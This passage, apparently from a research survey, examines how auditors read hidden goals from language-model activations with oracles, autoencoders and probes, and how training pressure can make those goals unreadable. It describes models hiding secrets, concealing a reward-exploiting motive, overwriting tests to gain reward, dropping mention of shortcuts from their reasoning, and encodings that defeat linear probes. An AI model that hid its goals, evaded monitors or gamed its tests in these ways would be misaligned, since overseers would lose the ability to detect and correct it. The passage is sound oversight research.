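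Torrielli and colleagues give an example of what an auditor sees in such a success. They read the same token of the same question in three versions of Gemma 3 12B. The moon model's description mentioned trivia about the moon and suggested "opposite of the sun" as a continuation. The ship model's description mentioned word associations for "ship", and the snow model's mentioned vocabulary for snow, ice and weather. All three presented this as the content of an educational quiz or word puzzle. None of the quoted passages mentions that the model is concealing a word.

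An auditor would therefore have to notice that the moon keeps coming up in conversations that have nothing to do with it. Repetition makes this easier. At rates of 14–27%, the word appears in roughly 10 to 19 of the descriptions for an average transcript, which is about 70 tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims which recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, and they rely on this when interpreting NLA descriptions.

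Reading every token may not be necessary either. Torrielli and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to choose which tokens to read based on their position and their role in the chat, such as user message or assistant reply. They counted an audit as successful if at least one description related to the secret word. Reading the chosen 5% of tokens, three or four per transcript, kept 95.8% of the success rate from reading them all, compared with 59.4% for a random 5%. However, the statistical model learned from transcripts with known secrets of the same kind, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have.

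### Finding a motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a model organism with a drive to exploit errors in reward models. This drive is closer to a hidden goal than a secret noun, which has no motive behind it. The model organism comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), and the version used here is based on Claude Haiku 3.5. It learned of 52 supposed preferences of reward models from invented research documents. Some are innocuous, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, while others are harmful, such as a preference against answers that recommend seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

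An auditor who asks for recipes can discover that the model adds chocolate to them. It is much harder to discover that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit documented errors in reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this the root cause, and they counted an auditing agent as successful only if its report established this cause. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with various combinations of tools, including conversation with the model, an NLA, a search through the training data, and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a sum of learned features.

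Agents could find the root cause using only conversation and an NLA, without access to the model's training data. The researchers had not trained the NLA on the invented documents, although they had built it from the model itself. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA descriptions across the reply, and found the habit described as a known reward-model bias. Such descriptions appeared most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn.

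The NLA also helped agents that could search all of the training data. It didn't help agents that could search only the pretraining data, because those agents tended to search for "reward model" and find the invented study almost immediately. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any combination. They picked up individual habits, including the one about chocolate, but missed the concept that connects them. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of habits that agents found, so it mainly helped them connect those habits to a motive.

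This success depended on reading a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. The NLAs that read two thirds of the way through the model missed the motive, and that is the usual depth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it for the three NLAs in their main evaluations, and the public NLAs that Torrielli and colleagues tested read from about the same depth. An auditor who followed this convention would have found the chocolate but not the motive behind it, even though nobody had trained the model to keep that motive out of its later layers.

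### What an oracle adds to an audit

AuditBench allows a broader comparison because it covers many behaviours and measures whether an auditor reaches the right conclusion. For each of 14 behaviours, Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models to show it, two on example conversations and two on documents, making 56 models in total. They then trained every model not to confess. One model in each pair received the milder treatment, supervised training on transcripts from which a language model had removed the confessions. The other was trained with a stronger method, KTO, which also used the original confessions as examples of what not to say.

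An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model and usually had one other tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The oracle tool ran the audited model on 50 general questions that an investigator might ask, and sampled five oracle descriptions at each token. Among document-trained models with the milder training against confession, the tool outperformed chat alone for 8 of the 14 behaviours. No other tool that uses a model's internals did better. The gain was largest for models that oppose AI regulation, with success rising from 1 run in 16 to 14 in 16.

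But two tools that use only text found the same behaviour in 15 of 16 runs. They have a helper model write many varied prompts and then collect the audited model's responses. Across all 56 models, the three tools of this kind succeeded in 51.6–58.0% of runs and were the best in the benchmark.

Neither the oracle nor any other internal tool helped the agent investigate a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. This is unsurprising for the oracle, which reads activations from general questions that give the model no reason to use the behaviour. The agent did much better with a text tool that made the model write user messages. The users in these messages said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up on this clue and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

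Training a model not to confess greatly changed how useful internal tools were. The table compares the five tools' average success rate with that of chat alone.

| How the model learned its behaviour | After milder training against confession | After stronger training against confession |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Rose from 40.2% to 46.9% | 3.5 points below chat alone |
| Example conversations | About 34% either way | 3.8 points below chat alone |

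These averages probably understate the oracle's contribution, because one of the five tools consistently made results worse. That tool is meant to make the model's answers more honest by adding a vector to its activations, but it often led models to confess to misconduct they had not been trained to commit, and the agent then followed these false leads.

Across all tools, the success rate averaged 51.3% for the document-trained models with milder training against confession, the easiest group. It averaged 22.2% for the conversation-trained models with stronger training against confession, the hardest group. In the hardest group, 9 of 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. The two groups differ in both stages of training, so we can't attribute the whole gap to training against confession.

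(A March 2026 post by Sheshadri and colleagues gives slightly different figures. The researchers later found a fault in the data for the stronger training, which had taught some models to write the user's next message. They retrained those models and repeated the experiments.)

Training on text made tools that read activations less useful, possibly because it changed the activations as a side effect. The oracle tool reads the model's response to probing questions, and the training changed how the model responds to them. The behaviour may be less active in those responses than it was before training.

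Alternatively, the activations may have stayed just as readable while the agent made worse use of them. An oracle's description is only a lead, and the agent has to confirm it by talking to the model, which is harder when the model reveals nothing. A noisy oracle can also take up effort that the agent would have put into good questions. Sheshadri and colleagues' post describes oracle responses as sometimes too general or noisy to guide an investigation.

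The benchmark contains clear examples of this second problem, though not with the oracle. In one, a model cheats on impossible coding tasks by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder identified features for the input and output formats of programming contests, closely related to this behaviour, but the agent that saw them still asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A drop in an agent's success therefore isn't enough to show that a goal has become less readable, and researchers also need to check the oracle's output directly.

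### A belief about being tested

The weakest results come from the model organism that marks its answer with § when it thinks a prompt is a test. Donnelly and colleagues built it from Qwen3.5-27B. They first trained the model on about 164,000 synthetic documents saying that models like it add this sign during evaluations. They then trained it on edited transcripts, which removed most mentions of tests and the sign from its reasoning. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the original model mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 14.0% of cases, and the organism did so in 0.5%.

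The organism's use of the sign depends on whether it has reason to think it is being tested. When the researchers stated in the system prompt that it was under evaluation, its use of the sign on HarmBench rose from 5.0% to 94.3%. When they stated that it was not, the rate fell below 1% on every test they tried. So the organism uses this information in its answers, though it rarely mentions it.

Donnelly and colleagues asked an oracle trained on the original model whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. The oracle did best on activations from just before the model started its reasoning, with a median AUROC of 0.632 across four sets of prompts. It scored 0.716 on a set of reasoning problems called BBH, 0.702 on a benchmark designed to study evaluation awareness, and only 0.562 on ordinary user conversations. It was no better than chance on the fourth set.

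Even 0.632 is an overestimate, because it is the best of 18 combinations of layer, wording and answer order, and Donnelly and colleagues chose it by its score on the same four sets. When they switched off the oracle's adapter and chose the best combination in the same way, the plain model reached 0.580, so the oracle's training added very little. The BBH score is also hard to interpret. Whether a prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make" alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973, so a reader could score well without detecting any belief about evaluation.

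Other readers also performed poorly. The best linear probe reached a median of 0.661. The best version of the Jacobian lens, a method related to the logit lens that accounts for what later layers usually do, reached 0.717 but was close to chance on one of the four sets.

One reason may be that the question doesn't quite match what the organism responds to. Its use of the sign correlates with how often the original model remarks that a prompt looks like a test question (rank correlation 0.42), but correlates slightly negatively with remarks that somebody intends to evaluate the model (−0.09). The organism may mostly be reacting to features such as a multiple-choice format. If so, an oracle asked whether the model believes it is being evaluated could answer "deployment" without misreading the activation.

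The content is also less stable than a Taboo word, which is the same in every conversation. Whether a prompt looks like a test varies by prompt, and the organism may not determine this until it has begun its answer. If so, earlier activations would not yet contain the result.

### What the training left alone

Some of these results are better baselines than others for a study of evasion. The hit rates for user gender and the Taboo words are high enough to show a drop, and the NLA experiment also measures how often the reader names a word that the model isn't hiding. The hit rate for the evaluation-awareness organism is already so low that it could hardly fall further. All of the activation oracles here were trained on models without the secret, and an oracle trained on the secret-keeping model itself may behave differently.

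The training objective explains why none of these models tells us how well a model could hide from a reader. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss for a prompt $x$ and a desired answer with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $p_\theta$ is the probability it gives to the next token. The methods that also use bad examples compare such probabilities for good and bad answers. Activations affect the loss only through these probabilities. If two versions of a model give the same probabilities, they have the same loss, even if an oracle can read the secret in one and not in the other.

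This training did not reward the model for hiding from the reader, so nothing pushed it towards the unreadable version. For a Taboo model, the easiest solution was probably to reuse the original model's direction for the secret word, which a reader trained on the original model can recognise. If the objective also penalised being read, the unreadable version would have a lower loss, and training would tend to favour it.

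## What training pressure can do to a model's representations

How strongly an activation reader's output affects a model's activations depends on how training uses that output. Some methods use it to change the activations directly, while others use it only to select which answers, models or examples to keep.

### How a reader's verdict gets into training

The most direct route is through the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Take a probe that gives a probability $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ that an activation $h$ carries the hidden goal. A developer can add the penalty $-\log(1-p)$, which is near zero when the probe finds nothing and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. Its slope with respect to the activation is

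$$\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\bigl[-\log(1-p)\bigr] = p\,w$$

Each training step therefore adjusts the weights to move the activation against $w$, the only direction the probe reads. The penalty has no term for the goal or for the model's behavior.

In reinforcement learning, the score can instead lower the reward. The model writes several responses to a prompt, the reader examines the activations behind each one, and the responses it flags earn less. If $p_\theta(y)$ is the probability of response $y$ and $R(y)$ its reward, training follows the gradient

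$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\bigr]$$

which makes well-rewarded responses more likely. The reward enters this formula as a plain number. But the reader is looking at the model's own activations, so the reward also depends on the weights, and the exact gradient would have a further term, $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta R(y)]$. That term would push on the activations much as a penalty in the loss does. Standard reinforcement learning leaves it out, so one might expect the pressure to change mainly what the model writes. If the reader examines a frozen copy of the model instead, the text is the only thing that training can change to lower the score.

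A developer can also leave the activation oracle out of training and use it only to choose between finished versions of the model. Any version with a clean report then arose without training against the oracle. Suppose that 5% of the available versions have lost the hidden goal, 0.1% have kept it in a form the oracle misses, and the oracle judges all the others correctly. About 98% of the versions with a clean report have then lost the goal. If the two rates are swapped, only about 2% have. Selection doesn't change the ratio of versions that lost the goal to versions that hide it, whereas a penalty in the loss or the reward can create evasive versions that would very rarely arise by chance. This difference shrinks if the developer keeps adjusting the training recipe until the report is clean, because many rounds of selection act somewhat like training.

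Data filtering is the least direct way to use an activation reader in training. The developer runs a model over possible training examples, uses the reader to examine its activations, and drops the examples it flags. The model trained on the remaining examples never receives a score from the reader. Filtering can remove the source of a hidden goal, but it leaves in any examples that teach the goal without being flagged.

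### Three ways to get a clean report

A clean report from the oracle has three possible causes, and the training penalty is equally low for all of them. The goal may be gone. The behaviour may have changed, so that the model pursues the same goal in ways the oracle never detected, or only in situations that nobody examines. Or the encoding may have changed, so that the model behaves as before but its activations look different to the oracle.

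Training favours the outcome that earns the model the most reward. Suppose a hidden behaviour earns an extra reward $b$, being flagged by the activation oracle carries a penalty $\lambda$, and evading the oracle reduces reward by $c$ through worse performance. The model then nets $b - \lambda$ if it continues openly, 0 if it gives up the behaviour, and $b - c$ if it evades the oracle. Once $\lambda$ is larger than $b$, giving up the behaviour is better than continuing openly. But the choice between giving up and evading depends only on whether $b$ is larger than $c$, so a heavier penalty can't change it. Making the oracle harder to evade or the behaviour less rewarding can.

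This treats training as a choice among finished models, but training proceeds by small steps and may never reach the best one. Still, it agrees fairly well with the experiments in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). Reward hacking means collecting reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the task. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems where it could overwrite the tests that were supposed to check its code. They penalised responses that a probe or a judging language model flagged, but most runs still ended in reward hacking.

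With the probe, the model's behaviour changed before its encoding did. The model first drifted towards hacks that the probe had failed to flag from the start. Later, when hacking was already common, its activations shifted, and the probe scored them lower than the original model's. Earlier work had not found such a shift from an ordinary reward penalty, and it is somewhat surprising given the missing term in the gradient. Making the unflagged responses more likely may also strengthen the internal states that went with them.

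For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that had the correct answer but gave the wrong verdict at random in 10% or 30% of cases. These did as well as or better than real readers that had been at least as accurate before training. Random mistakes have no pattern for a model to learn, so evasion is impossible and $c$ is in effect infinite. At 90% accuracy, the expected reward was about 0.8 for a hack and about 1.25 for an honest attempt. Adding easier problems also reduced hacking, as expected if honest attempts then earn more reward. Interventions that passed more of the monitor's signal into training suppressed hacking more, but models evaded them more often.

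A probe trained on examples from three earlier runs prevented hacking completely when the researchers repeated those runs, and the activations did not shift. In new runs the probe still suppressed hacking, but its score for the same kind of content fell by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probe would therefore be worse at detecting hacking if it came back, although this is not evasion in the sense used here, because little hacking was left to hide.

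Wong and colleagues then tried improved designs in two other settings, one where a medical chatbot earns reward for agreeing with patients' mistaken guesses and one where a model pads biographies with invented facts. Some of the designs reduced these habits to their level before training, so evasion is not inevitable. However, the model was small, and anyone who reads the answers closely can see these habits, unlike the goal of a scheming model.

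### How much an answer can contain

Information theory sets a limit on what any reader can report. Let $G$ be the model's goal, $h$ the activations an oracle receives, and $A$ the oracle's answer. The mutual information $I(h;G)$ measures, in bits, how much knowing $h$ reduces uncertainty about $G$. If the oracle has no other source of information about the goal, the data-processing inequality holds:

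$$I(A;G) \le I(h;G)$$

An oracle's answer cannot contain more information about the goal than the activations it reads. Suppose an auditor knows that a Taboo model hides one of 20 equally likely nouns, an uncertainty of $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits. If the activations narrow the choice to four equally likely nouns, 2 bits of uncertainty remain, so the activations carry about 2.3 bits. Even a perfect oracle would then name the right noun only one time in four.

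The condition about other sources matters because the goal in an autoencoder's output may come from the autoencoder's own weights, if it was built from the audited model, or from a leading question.

A model can have a goal that the activations an oracle reads carry no information about, because the goal is stored in the weights and activations reflect only what the model computes on a particular text. Suppose fine-tuning changed only the layers after layer $\ell$. On any fixed text, the activations up to layer $\ell$ are then identical to those of the clean base model, so an oracle that reads them learns nothing about the goal. But once the model has written an answer, every layer processes that answer as part of the text. Penalizing what a reader can detect at one layer may encourage the model to confine the goal to later layers, because the penalty does not constrain them.

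A goal can also be dormant on a given prompt, as the Bird Labs goal is with users on the free tier. Improving the oracle would not help in that case, so the auditor has to find a prompt that activates the goal.

The inequality can also help the auditor. Suppose fine-tuning changed only the layers up to $\ell$. The goal can then affect the output only through the activations at layer $\ell$, so these activations, taken over all tokens, carry at least as much information about the goal as the output does. If a Taboo model's hints identify the noun, its activations must too, and in a form that the unchanged later layers can use. This is a good reason to expect light fine-tuning to leave a goal readable, but the argument fails when training also changes the later layers, because they can then adapt to a new encoding.

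### A secret bit that linear probes miss

Mutual information ignores how hard a message is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with encrypted text. Given unlimited computation, anyone with the public key can recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with any fact about the message. But the encrypted version is nearly useless to a reader that only understands language.

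Their remedy is to define information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of readers that an observer is able to use. Each reader $f$ takes an activation and gives a probability to every possible goal. The uncertainty that remains is that of the best reader in the set:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(G \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 f[h](G)\bigr]$$

The usable information is the amount by which the activation lowers this uncertainty, compared with readers in the same set that receive no input:

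$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to G) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(G \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(G \mid h)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller set, processing can increase usable information, as decryption does. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not contradict the data-processing inequality, because processing creates no new information but can make existing information easier to use. Training can also make information harder to use.

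A small example has all the essentials. Imagine an activation with two entries. At first, one entry is a secret bit $s$, equal to 1 or −1, and the other is an unrelated bit $x_2$ that is equally often 1 and −1. A probe can read $s$ straight off. Now suppose training replaces the first entry with $x_1 = s \cdot x_2$. Since $x_2^2 = 1$, multiplying the entries gives the secret back: $s = x_1 \cdot x_2$. If $s$ is also equally often 1 and −1, four cases are equally likely:

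| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 |

Neither entry alone gives any information about $s$. When $x_1$ is 1, $s$ is 1 in one case and −1 in the other, and the same is true of $x_2$.

A linear probe that combines them isn't much more accurate. It outputs "1" when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ is positive. Being right in the top and bottom rows requires $w_1 + w_2 + b > 0$ and $-w_1 - w_2 + b > 0$. Adding these gives $b > 0$. The two middle rows require $w_1 - w_2 + b < 0$ and $-w_1 + w_2 + b < 0$, which together give $b < 0$. No linear probe can satisfy all four conditions, so the maximum is three rows out of four, or 75%. Setting $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and $b = -1$ achieves it.

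An auditor who trained a probe in the usual way would not reach even 75% accuracy. Ordinary training minimises the average surprise in the definition above, and for these four cases the minimum is at $w_1 = w_2 = b = 0$, where the probe gives a probability of one half in every case. The usable information for such probes is therefore exactly zero. A nonlinear reader can recover $s$ completely, since $|x_1 + x_2| - 1$ equals $s$ in every row, and a network with two hidden units can compute that.

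The change of code is reversible, so the mutual information is one bit both before and after. *Conditional probing* (2021) states that two representations are equally useful to an unlimited reader if each can be converted into the other. Real readers have limits, so the same conversion can make a fully readable secret impossible for them to read.

### What the example implies for oracles

An oracle is nonlinear, and after the saved activation enters at its second layer, dozens of layers remain that could multiply two entries. The rescaling also loses no information here, because all four vectors have the same length. The design of an oracle therefore does not prevent it from reading this code, so a proof that linear probes must fail does not extend to oracles.

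But an oracle that could learn to read a code may not have learned it. Usable information is defined by the best reader in the set, chosen using the new activations and the right answers. An auditor has one oracle with fixed weights, trained on activations from an ordinary model. The secret had its usual direction in those activations, and no example rewarded the oracle for multiplying these two entries. When given the new code, the oracle may read $x_1$ as the old secret bit and be wrong half the time, without any sign that something has changed.

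Retraining the oracle on the new activations could solve this, but an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no correct answers to train it on. Flexible readers make this harder, because Xu and colleagues' upper bound on the error in estimating usable information from a sample grows with the complexity of the set of readers. Quadrupling the number of examples typically halves the bound. A natural language autoencoder needs no labelled answers and could adapt to a new code more easily, although its descriptions would still have to express the secret in words that someone understands.

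The example also doesn't show how likely such a code is. The model has to read its own secret to act on it, so its later layers would have to learn the multiplication while its earlier layers learned the code. Small changes to an existing representation may be much easier for training to find. Even without a strange code or any training pressure on the audited model, an oracle can miss content that a linear probe decodes.

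### A classifier at chance, with the information still there

In fairness research, training has hidden information from one reader while leaving it available to another. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tried to train networks to process tweets without keeping information about the author's race, gender or age. They used small recurrent networks, not modern language models. An encoder turned each tweet into a vector, which a classifier used for an unrelated task, such as deciding whether the tweet was positive or negative.

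A second classifier, the adversary, learned to predict the author's attribute from the same vector while the encoder learned to make it fail. The encoder's loss was

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{encoder}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversary}}$$

so that the encoder gained whenever the adversary's error rose. Unlike a fixed probe, this adversary kept learning and could follow the encoder's changes. It still dropped to chance. In the sentiment task, it predicted the author's race correctly 49.0% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

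Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a fresh classifier on its vectors. This classifier had the same design, training data and test data as the adversary, and it reached 56.0% accuracy. On tweets not used in the earlier training, a fresh classifier reached 59.7%. The table gives the accuracy of fresh classifiers in all four settings.

| Task | Attribute | After ordinary training | After training against an adversary |
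|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The training removed much of the information about race. It removed very little about gender and age, though the adversary's accuracy was also around 50% for those attributes. Anyone who relied on the adversary would have concluded that none of the four encoders retained the information. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once helped somewhat, but no method removed all of it.

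An accuracy of 56% on a single tweet can still matter, because an author's race stays the same across tweets and predictions from many of them can be combined. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 tweets by one author would be right about 89% of the time. Real errors are not fully independent, so the gain would be smaller. A hidden goal also persists across conversations, so an auditor could combine evidence from as many activations as the budget allows.

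In one respect, a hidden goal should be harder to remove than these attributes, because a model needs information about a goal to act on it, whereas the encoder could do its task without information about the author's race. But Elazar and Goldberg knew the right label for every tweet and could train a new classifier on those labels. Their result is therefore good evidence that information often survives, but weaker evidence that an auditor would find it.

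### Evidence from probes and one autoencoder

Experiments confirm that language models can evade tools that read their activations, though the tools tested were mostly simple. Bailey and colleagues showed that a model could evade probes, but this reduced its performance on the complex task of writing database queries. *Neural Chameleons* reports that evasion can carry over to probes not used in training. *Can You Hide From a Natural Language Autoencoder?* describes a small 2026 test in which an autoencoder was made to largely miss a secret, though this weakened the behaviour to some extent.

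None of these experiments used an activation oracle. The autoencoder test comes closest, because its verbalizer, like an oracle, has to turn an activation into words. No one has yet directly measured how far training against an oracle can lower its hit rate while the audited model keeps and uses its goal, so for now estimates have to come from probes. Oracles may not be harder to evade than probes, since a more complicated function offers more ways for a small change in input to alter the answer.

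The loss of performance on demanding tasks shows that $c$ in the earlier calculation was above zero for those tasks. A model might be able to hide a goal with little loss of performance if the goal matters only occasionally and takes little computation. Hiding a plan that the model has to keep track of throughout a long task would probably reduce performance more.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

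Developers can apply training pressure without meaning to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

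Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report. The training run was small and did not contribute to any production model. The 61% refers to how often words associated with shortcuts appeared. Over the same period, features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, so the penalty had not made the model more honest in its work. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, such words stayed about as frequent throughout, which makes it fairly likely that the penalty caused the model to use them less.

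The two measures of openness differ. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, while mentioned ones became only about 10% less common. Most of the suspicious words that disappeared would then have come from reasoning that still revealed the shortcut. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement, while one that compared the reasoning with the solution would have shown a decline.

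OpenAI had found the same pattern a year and a half earlier. Its *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising bad intentions in a model's reasoning did not stop most of the misbehaviour and taught the model to hide its intent. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, describes similar accidents at Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. (CoT is short for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.) Redwood adds that Anthropic's claims about risk did not rest heavily on this reasoning, so keeping it informative was not a top priority.

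There are reasons to expect training pressure to affect activations differently from text. A model can leave a thought out of its written reasoning and still carry it in its activations, so it may lose very little by omitting it. But if information about a shortcut disappears from every layer and token, the model can no longer use it. Models also have practice in controlling what they write. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has a very strong ability to control its written reasoning, but this does not imply similar control over its activations.

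Other differences point the opposite way. Reasoning has to remain readable text, while an activation has thousands of entries and doesn't have to resemble anything a person would recognise. A penalty in the loss can also adjust those entries directly, while a penalty on text has to work through whole words.

The Google figures cover only text, so they do not show whether the unmentioned shortcuts were still readable in the activations. If they were, an oracle would be most useful when written reasoning failed to reveal the shortcuts. But training on text also changes activations, and a model that has learned not to write about shortcuts might represent them less clearly at the tokens where it used to mention them.

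### Whether to train on a reader at all

Long, in *can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique*, quotes the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who argues that developers should train a model only on its output, and not on what they find when they inspect how it produced that output. Training on those findings, he says, teaches the model to defeat the inspection technique, so developers lose sight of the model's workings where they most need to see them.

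Companies have adopted parts of this rule. OpenAI advises against strong optimisation pressure on the written reasoning of its most capable models. A developer who doesn't want to show users the raw reasoning can show them a separate model's summary and leave the original unchanged. Google's safety report, as quoted in the commentary *Gemini 4 Argon*, says the company avoids training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal.

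Even so, Google uses what its monitors find to make its training environments harder to exploit. This is sensible, but it still lets the monitors influence the next model, because only the loopholes they detect get closed. The commentary suggests that such indirect pressure may be one reason written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor, although it reports no sign that measures like Google's have done much damage so far. Isolating a reader from training completely would mean never acting on its findings, which would leave little reason to have one.

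One argument for using activation readers in training is that they can do things other signals can't. *Features as Rewards* (2026) used probes to reward a Google model with 12 billion parameters for correcting or retracting its false statements. Checking the same statements with Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search would have cost an estimated $344,064 for the first 300 training steps. The probes were also useful without training the model. They picked from up to 256 possible corrections that the model wrote for each false statement. Results improved with the number of candidates, and the probes chose better than the model did when it judged the text itself. Picking answers with probes puts no pressure on the model's activations, as long as nobody trains on the chosen answers.

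Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues more generally that researchers could use a misalignment detector to test ways of preventing or removing misalignment, and perhaps train against the detector. A more robust detector is more useful for this. But it is hard to know whether a detector is robust, because it gives the same reading when it has stopped working as when the misalignment is gone.

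One compromise is to train on some readers and keep others for checking. The paper *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that a strict division between training and evaluation signals is misleading, since almost everything in a training objective already has some connection with alignment. Some signals are better used in training and others kept for evaluation, and what developers leave out of training determines how well they can measure alignment afterwards.

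Reserve readers help only if they don't fail along with the reader used in training. A different reader will probably still find the content if the model evades a probe by exploiting that probe's particular mistakes, but it may fail too if the model has learned a general way of making content hard to read. Evasion can carry over to unseen probes, so this is a serious worry, and a second probe on the same layer is a weak safeguard. An oracle that reads other layers might be a better one, though nobody has measured how strongly its failures correlate with a probe's.

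The risk of training on a probe also depends on whether anyone can check its results by other means. A false statement in a biography can be looked up, so a developer who trains on a probe for false statements will find out if the probe stops working. If a model has a hidden goal that it never acts on during testing, the developer may have no such check. Auditors most need tools that can detect these goals, so the case for keeping those tools out of training is strongest.

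## When the oracle learns to ignore what the model hides

In the summer of 2026, two teams found that training an oracle on the activations of the model it was meant to audit made the oracle worse at finding that model's secret. An auditor might train an oracle this way to give it practice with the activations it has to read. The oracles became worse because the model already had the secret when they were trained on it. Neither team had put any pressure on the audited models to become unreadable.

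### Five secret words and three kinds of oracle

Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They made four of these Taboo models for each word. Two were cooperative and gave hints without saying the word. The other two were strict, with extra training to refuse attempts to extract the word. One model of each type was trained only on Taboo data, and the other on an equal mix of Taboo data and ordinary chat.

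They trained one oracle on activations from the original Qwen3-8B, and then trained more oracles in the same way on activations from the Taboo models. For a model that hides "leaf", this gives three kinds of oracle to compare:

- a base oracle, trained on the original model
- an other-word oracle, trained on a model that hides, say, "moon"
- a same-word oracle, trained on a model that hides "leaf"

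The oracles read a middle layer across a model's entire reply and answered the question "What is the secret word in this text?" The replies came from five kinds of prompt. Some prompts asked for a hint, some demanded the word (for example, by posing as an administrator), and some told the model to think about the word without revealing it. A fourth kind also asked for a hint, but the researchers replaced the model's reply with a fixed neutral phrase such as "I understand." The fifth kind asked questions unrelated to the game, such as "What is 15 times 27?"

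For cooperative models trained only on Taboo data, the table shows how often each oracle named the exact word, averaged over the five words.

| Condition | Base oracle | Other-word oracle | Same-word oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Demand for the word | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| Instruction to think about the word | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| Fixed neutral reply | 68% | 4% | Under 1% |
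| Unrelated question | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The hint figures are the paper's main result. A caption describes them as averages over all conditions, but they match only the hint rows in the detailed tables. The scores are 99%, 86% and 51% if near misses such as "foliage" for "leaf" count as correct.

When the replies contain hints, an oracle may do well just by solving the clues. The neutral replies rule this out because their text is the same for every model. The base oracle still named the word 68% of the time on these, so it was detecting something that fine-tuning had added to the activations. The same-word oracle almost never named it. But the other-word oracle did little better, so most of the drop in accuracy in this condition doesn't depend on the particular word.

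A model with two secrets gives cleaner evidence that an oracle's blind spot is specific to the word hidden by the model it was trained on. Bersia and Gaintseva trained one model to hide both "leaf" and "moon" and gave its activations to several oracles. When the model gave hints, the base oracle assigned a probability of 0.060 to "leaf" and 0.320 to "moon". An oracle trained on a leaf model assigned 0.011 and 0.239, which is about 82% lower for "leaf" and 25% lower for "moon". An oracle trained on a moon model assigned 0.069 and 0.143, which is slightly higher for "leaf" and about 55% lower for "moon".

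The blind spot was much smaller in the other groups of models. When half of a cooperative model's training data was ordinary chat, the base, other-word and same-word oracles named the word on 78%, 73% and 66% of hint prompts. For strict models trained only on Taboo data, the figures were 44%, 39% and 37%, and for "wave" the same-word oracle did slightly better than the other-word oracles. These strict models refused over 90% of demands for the word. No oracle, including the base oracle, could name the word from those refusals, so a blind spot could hardly lower the scores.

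### Does the word survive inside the oracle?

A same-word oracle could fail because it never extracts the word from the activations, or because it extracts the word but doesn't say it. To find out which, Bersia and Gaintseva trained linear probes on the oracles' own activations to identify which of five words the audited model was hiding. On hint prompts, probes near the end of the network identified the word about 93% of the time for the oracles trained on Taboo models and 94% for the base oracle, compared with 20% for guessing. They conclude that the word is still present in the oracle's activations but is lost before the oracle answers.

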